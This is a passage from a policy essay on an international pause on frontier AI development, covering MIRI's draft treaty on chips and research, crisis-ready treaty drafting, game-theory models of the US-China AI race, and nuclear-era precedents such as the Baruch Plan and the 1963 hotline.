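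Leaving existing models in use is also riskier than it was in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of the time would probably do little to advance superintelligence. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the leading companies' research. A pause agreed now would probably need controls on how companies use their best models, and Scher and colleagues consider such controls harder to verify than a limit on training.

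### Chips and research

Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the training limits. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue to rent them out or run existing models. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, and a cluster below that size would need two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned.

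The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate all such clusters. Its drafters expect inspectors to begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day one hundred, but to take two years to find the smallest. This delay matters less than it seems because the largest clusters hold most of the chips, though anyone who wanted to cheat would have an obvious reason to divide their hardware into small groups.

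New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and the council could cap annual production.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A country that wanted to break out would first have to rebuild an industry, which might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable. The table shows the drawback of that choice. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could cross the upper limit within hours. Building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer, but other countries would have far less time to react than if the chips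 had been destroyed.

The ban on research is probably the hardest part for a free society to accept. It covers better general training methods, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, alternatives to machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues include it because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no permission would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. A single discovery could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

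To police the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical to frontier work. They also propose paying former AI researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

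### Whom a pause would favour

American officials may fear that any pause helps whichever country is behind, because the leader cannot extend its lead while its rival catches up. The draft guards against this by stopping both countries from training larger models, so a rival that kept to the rules could not overtake. The United States would still make real concessions. It could no longer use its much larger stock of chips to produce better models, and it would lose most of its power to keep AI chips from China, since members could normally buy them from one another.

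China would have at least as much to complain about. American companies would keep the best existing models. China's chipmakers are trying to reproduce each step of the foreign supply chain, and the ban on improving chip fabrication would probably stop them before they succeeded. Sales of chipmaking machines would also need the council's consent, so the United States could block them. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse limits for as long as it believes it can catch up, and a treaty that froze the present ranking would give it another reason to refuse. To get China to sign, Washington might have to offer more chips or more access to American models, and many American officials would see either as giving up the lead.

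### Violators and countries that stay out

If one member suspects another, it can demand an explanation within five days and then ask for an inspection, which the host must allow within 24 hours of the council's approval. The council can respond to a violation with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips or a call for sanctions.

The draft also lets any member act alone against a state or company that credible evidence shows is building superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, except that the parties would have agreed in advance on what is forbidden. Other members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but the United States seems unlikely to keep that promise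 if a Chinese missile hits a data centre in Texas.

The agreement also has to deal with countries that don't join, because one careless project anywhere could defeat its purpose. In a follow-up post, MIRI proposes to attract members with access to the coalition's computing clusters, along with technical help and lower costs for poorer countries. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries. They would forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or assist prohibited research abroad, so that a company could not evade the ban by moving its laboratory.

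These measures would work best against countries that depend on American or Chinese trade and have few chips. Small numbers of researchers are harder to contain, and MIRI accepts that a partial pause cannot remove the danger, because reckless developers would continue after cautious ones slowed down. MIRI offers the treatment of North Korea and Iran as a model, but that record is less reassuring than it suggests, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world has survived that failure, but by MIRI's account it could not survive even one such failure with superintelligence.

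### How the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date. A member could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need controls on misuse and theft, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. The proposal leaves the details open. The two leading powers would have to agree that the conditions had been met, so either could prolong the halt by refusing.

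Critics of pauses worry that if companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods during a pause, the first training runs afterwards could produce a sudden jump in capability, just when society has lost practice in adapting to new models. This risk would be especially high if the pause limited only the size of training runs. If world AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year and training methods kept improving threefold a year, developers could have almost a hundred times as much effective computing power after two years. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because companies would buy fewer chips they couldn't use and researchers would have trouble testing ideas without large runs.

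The MIRI draft deals better than milder proposals do with the danger of a jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends. It restricts research and chip production during the halt and would resume development through a monitored project instead of letting every company start at once. This protection depends on the most intrusive parts of the agreement, so if negotiators drop the research ban to win support, they also bring back much of the danger.

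### Preparing the agreement before the crisis

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign their treaty and propose building up to it in stages. First, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries would begin tracking chips. Each would then tell the other confidentially where its data centres are and give notice of large training runs. Only then would the two countries test ways of checking how chips are used and negotiate the limits.

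Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that ordinary diplomacy will get that far without a crisis. They conclude from earlier crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health that a shock is most likely to lead to lasting rules when the problem is clear, the harm falls about equally on the major powers, and technical experts and institutions for cooperation are already in place, with the experts holding authority. A runaway AI agent that disabled payments in the United States and China on the same day might meet the conditions on clarity, shared harm and expert authority, but an accident in one country that its government blamed on the other would not, even if the underlying danger were the same. In either case, no institution yet has authority over frontier training in both countries.

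Their main recommendation is to write treaty texts in advance. Governments would settle the core obligations, the language and the broad approach to compliance, then divide the rest into modules that negotiators could adapt to the crisis. The recommendation draws on the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to phase the gases down, which let them act quickly once they agreed. But Kigali amended a treaty that already had working institutions, and an AI pause would have none to build on.

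Lawyers could begin this work now. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues would leave the difficult questions of enforcement, shared costs and limits on sovereignty until governments are asked to approve the agreement. This makes drafting easier, but a pause is most likely to fail on these questions. A text that postponed them might save weeks in a crisis but still give neither side a reason to trust it. Inspectors who had already rehearsed together, as in MIRI's third stage, would help more.

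Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree on "red lines" beforehand, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Crossing one would trigger an agreed response without a new negotiation. They would use existing bodies where possible. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and AI safety institutes could receive formal emergency powers. They would set up cross-border response teams first with allies that already share intelligence. Starting with allies makes sense for containing an incident quickly, but it does little to bring in China.

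Back channels and expert contacts are more useful for that. In Wilkinson and colleagues' plan, slow public forums would develop a shared vocabulary that officials would use in private during a crisis. Unofficial experts have already begun talking. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss loss of control with their counterparts. People who have had such conversations could at least recognise a warning as genuine, though they cannot commit their governments.

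A country can make some preparations on its own. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend better protection for model weights and important algorithms. This would help a country even if it never signs a pause. It would also support a pause by making it harder for thieves to take a restricted model to a country outside the agreement.

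### How much to pause

People who want to restrain AI development disagree about how far to go and for how long. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). MIRI would stop more work sooner but allow it to resume one day. Congress cannot bind a Chinese laboratory, so the bill would still need an international agreement to stop development in other countries.

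Some researchers think a pause of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do decades of safety research in that time. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if done very carefully, but call it "an irresponsible gamble" because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason to doubt a fixed deadline, but it does not show that a pause would need to last decades. A pause with conditions for ending could be short if the research went well.

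A narrower pause would restrict only AI systems that automate AI research. It would leave most commercial uses alone and target the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which could otherwise move too fast for any government to respond. But the same coding agent can improve both a shopping website and the code used to train AI models, so inspectors would have to learn what companies use their models for, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

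The mildest option is to slow development without stopping it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments of this kind in September 2026, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). That month the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, urged the American and Chinese governments to discuss loss of control and ways to "pace the frontier", without expecting a treaty. A slower pace requires less of each country and gives defenders more time. But it is hard to define, and if a dangerous threshold exists, developers would still reach it later. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to speeches at the United Nations, welcomed calls for pacing but said the situation's urgency required practical solutions.

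Supporters also disagree on whether trust must come first. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular technical exchanges, and discussing red lines and limits on releasing models only after the exchanges have restored some trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, prefers shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that work without trust. Her approach suits a fast-moving technology better, because building trust may take longer than the time available. It also depends almost entirely on verification. According to one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

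Public concern does not settle which version to choose. A forum explainer by josefely (2026), *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Many people want a slowdown because of jobs, inequality or the electricity that data centres use. The MIRI draft would do little for them at first, since companies could keep replacing workers with existing models and running the same data centres. A politician who promised a pause on those grounds might win support for signing it but lose that support within a year or two.

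## Whether a shared scare changes the incentive to race

A frightening incident gives governments reasons both to pause AI development and to fear pausing. If AI looks more dangerous, a pause would prevent more harm. If it also looks more powerful, a rival that secretly kept working through the pause would gain more. A simple calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows how these effects combine.

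Suppose a government is choosing between countermeasures alone and a pause. Countermeasures cost K and leave a probability d of a catastrophe that would cost C. A pause lowers the probability to p, but the government gives up benefits worth V, and there is a chance q that its rival cheats successfully and overtakes it, which would cost L. The expected cost is K + dC with countermeasures and V + pC + qL with a pause. The pause is the better choice when q is below

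q* = (K + (d − p)C − V) / L

So q* is the highest chance of successful cheating that the government should accept. C is 1,000, K is 20 and V is 40 throughout the table.

| Situation | d | p | L | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scare | 0.12 | 0.04 | 400 | 0.15 |
| The scare doubles both probabilities | 0.24 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.35 |
| The scare also makes AI look more powerful | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
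| AI looks no more powerful, and defences improve | 0.14 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.10 |

Before the scare, the government should accept a pause if the chance of successful cheating is below 15%. Once the scare has doubled both probabilities, a pause would remove 16 percentage points of risk instead of eight, and the government can accept a chance of successful cheating of more than one in three. In the third row, officials have also concluded that being overtaken would be a disaster in itself. They now fear AI far more than before the incident but are slightly less willing to pause. In the last row, better defences have removed most of the extra danger. Catastrophe is still more likely than before the scare, but a pause would remove only six points of risk, so the government should be harder to persuade than it was at the start.

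q* depends more on the gap between d and p than on the size of either. If the incident convinced officials that disaster was more likely even with a pause, raising d to 0.24 and p to 0.16, q* would stay at 0.15.

The formula leaves out the chance that the rival overtakes openly when there is no pause. A 5% chance of that would raise q* by five percentage points. The formula also omits the danger that a cheating rival causes the catastrophe itself, which would lower q*, and the fact that a government could buy many of the same defences during a pause. Its biggest simplification is treating q as fixed. Whether a rival cheats depends on how likely it is to be caught, what it fears, and what it expects the other government to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, deals with such expectations.

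### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that, in a race to AGI, a worse possible disaster may make neither side more careful, contrary to what one would expect.

In Tan's model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI. The longer they wait, the likelier the system is to be safe, because researchers have had more time to work on it. The first country to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the disaster strikes both countries equally. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, X its value, D the damage each country suffers in a disaster, and I the cost of deployment. The expected payoffs are then:

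- for the country that deploys first, πX − (1 − π)D − I
- for the country that follows, −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πX is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, is worth 50 and costs 10 to deploy, and each country would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The leader can expect to lose 170 and the follower 200. Both results are terrible, but a country that thinks its rival is about to deploy does better by going first. If each country would lose 2,000 in a disaster, the expected losses rise to 370 and 400, but the advantage of going first is still 30.

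In this example, a country would deploy before its rival if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the damage raises the upper threshold to 512.5 and doesn't change the lower one, so a greater danger widens the range in which countries deploy against their own interests. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. In Tan's race, a country that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistake.

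Tan therefore expects a warning shot to have little effect on its own. It could even speed up the race if each country believes that it is the more careful one. That belief gives a country an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium" and calculates as the damage from a disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. Suppose a country gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 79.5%. If the damage is 1,000, that difference lowers the value the system must have for the country to deploy it from 12.5 to 6.25. If a warning shot then doubles the country's estimate of the damage, the threshold drops to zero, and the country would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying a slightly less safe one.

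By the same reasoning, a country that comes to think its rival is safer has less reason to race. A government might come to think so if its own laboratory had caused the incident, but governments rarely think that well of a rival. If the accident involved companies from both countries, each government might more easily conclude that the other country was the careless one.

A scare might also lower both countries' estimates of how safe their systems are, which would slow the race slightly in Tan's model. If this estimate (π) fell from 80% to 60%, the threshold for deploying first would rise from 12.5 to about 17, while the value needed to justify deployment would rise to 683.

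These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the loser gets almost nothing, which makes coming second intolerable. The second is that a country can only lead or follow, and the follower's payoff already includes the other country's deployment. Tan therefore leaves out the case in which neither deploys. In the example, both countries would get zero for the time being if they held off, which is much better than losing 170, so a country that was confident its rival would wait would have good reason to wait too. Tan acknowledges that the model begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. That may describe the last weeks of a race quite well, but it fits less well when AGI is still some way off and the same accident has just frightened two governments.

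Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change those payoffs. A developer could put up a large deposit and forfeit it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. For the developer's decision to reflect both countries' interests, the deposit would have to be twice the damage each country would suffer, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example above, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 49%, and would have to trust the winner to hand it over just after the winner had become far stronger.

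Inspection can help or harm safety in this model. A country that can see its rival is years from AGI has time to work on safety. But if it learns that the rival is about to succeed, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan suggests addressing this by combining inspection with prize-sharing.

### When a pause is in each state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. Most of them are philosophers, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, each state pauses only if that serves its own interests, and they don't assume that states trust each other.

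In Roussel and colleagues' model, a front-runner and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing doesn't face this risk. The model also includes the size of the front-runner's lead, how much better it is to win than to lose, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built.

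A safe win scores 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss scores 0. A catastrophe has a negative score, and the size of that score, called "severity" here, is the most important number in the model. A severity of 2 means catastrophe is twice as far below losing as losing is below winning. In an influential 2016 model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman capped the harm from catastrophe at the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues remove that cap, since human extinction could be far worse than defeat.

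The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty.

| Front-runner's chance of winning if both pause | Severity above which a mutual pause can hold | Severity above which it is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. When the countries are level and severity is below 1.6, the only stable outcome is a race. When severity is above 8.9, each country would pause even if its rival kept racing. Between those figures, a pause and a race are both stable, and each country does best by matching the other's choice.

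This middle case is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag is better for both, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned should go after a rabbit. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition in AI between the United States and China resembles this game more than a race. It also argues that part of the reward for cooperating is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

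Further down the table, the country that is behind has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause, because it would probably lose a careful contest. When the leader's chance of winning is 88%, it would pause at severities from about 1.4 to 3.6, but the laggard would race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It suggests that China would be harder to persuade than the United States while China trails. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, similarly expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

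Analysts disagree about whether a close race makes a pause easier. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because both powers would get transformative AI at about the same time, preserving the balance between them. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint is strongest when the two are evenly matched. Their formulas partly support both views. Evenly matched countries can sustain a pause at a lower severity than unequal ones, but over a wide range of severities they could just as easily end up racing.

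A scare could help in this model by making racing look riskier. If it doubled the estimated chance of catastrophe from racing to 30%, without making racing any faster, the severity needed for a pause between evenly matched countries would fall from 1.6 to 0.3. But the model measures severity relative to the value of winning, so an incident that made catastrophe look twice as bad and victory twice as valuable would leave severity unchanged. The third row of the first table shows the same problem.

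An incident could also show that superintelligence is closer or more feasible than people had thought. Roussel and colleagues find that such certainty encourages racing. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the threshold between evenly matched countries from 1.6 to about 0.8, because neither can then be sure that a sprint would succeed. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% has almost the same effect. The Rideout strategy aims to build defences that make coming second less damaging. Such defences could therefore make a pause easier to sustain, even though the strategy's designers don't want one.

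Roussel and colleagues think governments already take loss of control more seriously. They point to public letters by AI researchers, a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing concern, but weak evidence that governments are close to the threshold, because a state gives up very little by signing a declaration or founding an institute, and neither limits how capable AI systems can become. The evidence also doesn't show how much more governments have come to value winning, and the model depends on how that compares with their growing concern about loss of control.

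The pause in this model is also easier to accept than a real one would be. It makes development perfectly safe and ends with one country winning superintelligence, so it is closer to a slow, careful race than to an indefinite halt. States choose once, and there are no inspectors or penalties. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a pause could be unfeasible even if it was in both states' interests. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, state flatly that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that is true only if leaders fear catastrophe enough and, in many cases, only if each also expects the other to hold back.

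### RAND's two studies of the AGI race

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if neither had informed.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out when the race to AGI really has this structure. Each of two countries chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which represents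 the added danger to everyone. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, that gain is 16. The next table uses these made-up values to show one country's expected payoff before and after a scare raises the shared cost from 10 to 30.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival keeps to normal pace | Rival accelerates |
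|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal pace | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 30 | Normal pace | 60 | 14 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by keeping to the normal pace. When the cost is 30, a country whose rival keeps to the normal pace gets 60 by doing the same and 46 by accelerating, but it should still accelerate if its rival does. The scare has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both countries can hold back but can also still end up racing.

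*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction with nuclear weapons. Building them may be a prisoner's dilemma, while using them when each side can destroy the other is closer to a stag hunt. The post's author adds in a comment that both sides may prefer a race to a mutual pause when the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the risk of catastrophe is very low. Governments that preferred a race before an incident would need a bigger scare to choose a pause than governments that already regretted racing.

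Real governments can also revise their choices as they go. If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, theory predicts betrayal throughout. Neither has anything to lose by betraying in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If they don't know which round will be the last, the threat of retaliation can keep both cooperating. AGI complicates this because its arrival would end the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round and that countries earn interim benefits, such as income from less advanced AI, until it does.

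In the first case, countries choose a pace at the outset and keep to it. With a shared cost of 10, restraint holds only if the normal pace brings higher interim benefits than accelerating alone, by about 0.7 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and by 6 if the chance is 50%. This condition is hard to meet because a country that accelerates will often have better products to sell. With a shared cost of 30, restraint can hold even if it means losing some income, up to 1.6 per round at a 10% chance and 14 at a 50% chance. News that AGI is close therefore encourages restraint only if countries fear AGI enough, and otherwise encourages racing.

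The threat of retaliation makes restraint much easier to sustain. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger", in which both countries keep to the normal pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, so a cheat gains a head start for only one round. If interim benefits are the same at every pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, restraint can hold whenever the shared cost is above 1.6, compared with 16 when the countries choose only once. At a 50% chance per round, the threshold rises to 8. But the threat works only if each country quickly notices when the other accelerates, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that repeated play makes verification even more important.

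RAND's other study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It also begins with the United States and China in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that might come with an AGI breakthrough), followed by repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation to prevent the spread of AGI appear only in the final version, which adds dangers that accumulate over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned systems.

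The two RAND studies therefore differ on the effect of repeated rounds. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country can only change its pace, so more rounds give its rival more opportunities to retaliate and a better chance of deterring it. In Root's model, countries have more aggressive options, including a preemptive strike, and a country that waits may give its rival time to build a decisive weapon. If Mazarr is right that such a strike could not succeed without nuclear weapons, this option may matter less in practice than in Root's model, though a leader who overestimated its chances might still order an attack.

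### Where the models really disagree

Tan's cancellation effect also appears in the figures for Abraham and colleagues' model. When the rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 30, because it suffers that loss either way. So the models have largely the same implication for what a country should do once its rival has started to race. They differ on whether a country can reasonably expect its rival to hold back.

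A shared scare could change that expectation. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning each government understands the danger, knows that the other does too, and knows that the other knows this. A public accident that both governments watch on the same day might create common knowledge, which secret intelligence about an accident cannot easily do. Each government would still need to know how the other intended to respond.

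One country could show its intentions by slowing down first. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. A company would stop capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if others did not follow. None of these models includes such a conditional offer between states, but the RAND figures suggest when it might work. With a shared cost of 30, a rival that could see the first country had slowed would do better to slow down too, getting 60 instead of 46. With a cost of 10, it would accelerate and get 66. Irving warns that the evidence of whether others had followed would be ambiguous, and that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. Governments would have the same difficulty.

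The models also differ on the size of the prize. Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything, and the suicide region disappears if the loser can count on half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. They add that the best reason for racing, stopping an adversary from dominating, is equally a reason for an agreement that stops both sides. According to Abraham and colleagues, a scare could shrink the prize directly, because small accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash that stalls development and so reduces the advantage of racing.

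The model by Roussel and colleagues depends most on how leaders compare defeat with catastrophe, which nobody can measure. A ruling party that expected defeat to end its rule might see little difference between losing to a rival and losing control of an AI system, even though human extinction is worse than coming second. For such a government, severity would be close to zero, and even a serious scare might not raise it enough to change its incentive to race.

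Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. If they don't, one unconvinced government is enough to restart the race. Suppose that after an incident Washington puts the shared cost at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, perhaps because Chinese officials blame American carelessness and trust their own engineers. Beijing would then accelerate regardless of what Washington did, and Washington would do better to accelerate too, despite its fear.

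## What states did after earlier shocks

Governments have previously had to choose between protecting themselves from a dangerous technology and restraining it. Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and biological weapons each produced a shock that frightened several governments at once. The table compares four of these cases on the same questions.

| Shock | Whom it harmed or threatened | What other states could check | What states agreed, and how soon | What they built or bought |
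|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | Japan, then potentially everyone | Very little inside the Soviet Union | Nothing; the talks were dead within 18 months | Atomic bombs, on both sides |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Both superpowers and their allies | Nuclear tests above ground, but not all those below it | A hotline in eight months and a partial test ban in nine | More underground tests, laboratories and monitoring |
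| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet Union and much of Europe | Fallout that crossed a border | Conventions on warning and assistance in five months | Radiation monitors and emergency plans |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | The United States | Very little inside laboratories | Nothing new | Biodefence, at about $4 billion in the first year |

### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 alarmed the United States itself. American officials knew that other countries would eventually build their own bombs, but disagreed about when. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led wartime research, thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, guessed twenty years.

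Early in 1946, a board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer considered how to enforce a worldwide ban on atomic weapons. They did not want to rely on inspection alone, because much of the work of producing nuclear fuel is the same whether the owner wants electricity or bombs. Inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions, as they would with AI. The consultants proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. A government that opened its own plant would then be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for.

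They would have left safer work to individual countries, partly because they expected engineers to be able to "denature" nuclear fuel, which meant contaminating it so that it was useless for bombs. Twenty-five years later, nobody had shown that this worked.

The consultants said nothing about punishment because, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they didn't want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, insisted on adding penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told delegates that "adequate defense does not exist" against the weapon. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, with no country able to protect them by using its Security Council veto. He said that a state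 that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also wanted to keep the veto. Each side's plan would have made the other take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. The United States, under Gromyko's plan, would have destroyed its main answer to the much larger Soviet army without knowing whether Moscow was building a bomb in secret.

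Baruch's penalties probably made agreement harder without making the plan much more enforceable. *Atomic Age*, a Time magazine report from the end of the negotiations, pointed out that a country prepared to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept the punishment.

Soviet archives suggest that better drafting would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the Soviet position on inspection softened somewhat. In October 1946, a scientific adviser warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether, and the following month Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A memory that old is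 weak evidence on its own, but it fits a Soviet diplomat's statement to one of Baruch's aides in 1946 that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, within the time Bush and Conant had predicted.

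The case is discouraging for supporters of an AI pause because Baruch started from their main premise, that no defence would be good enough. The Soviet government may well have believed him. It concluded that it needed its own bomb to deter an attack it could not block. A Chinese government as far behind in AI, and as frightened of American AI, might reason the same way.

### The hotline and the partial test ban

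In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war before Moscow agreed to remove them. By then neither side had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and both leaders had seen how easily they could have lost control of events.

The first agreement was on communication. Both governments had proposed better links between leaders earlier in 1962, but the Soviet Union would not separate its proposal from a much larger disarmament plan, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In December, the United States suggested agreeing on such measures one at a time. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. It provided for a telegraph line from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967,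 Washington used the line to prevent Moscow from misreading the movements of American ships. The agreement did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because each side could see whether its messages arrived.

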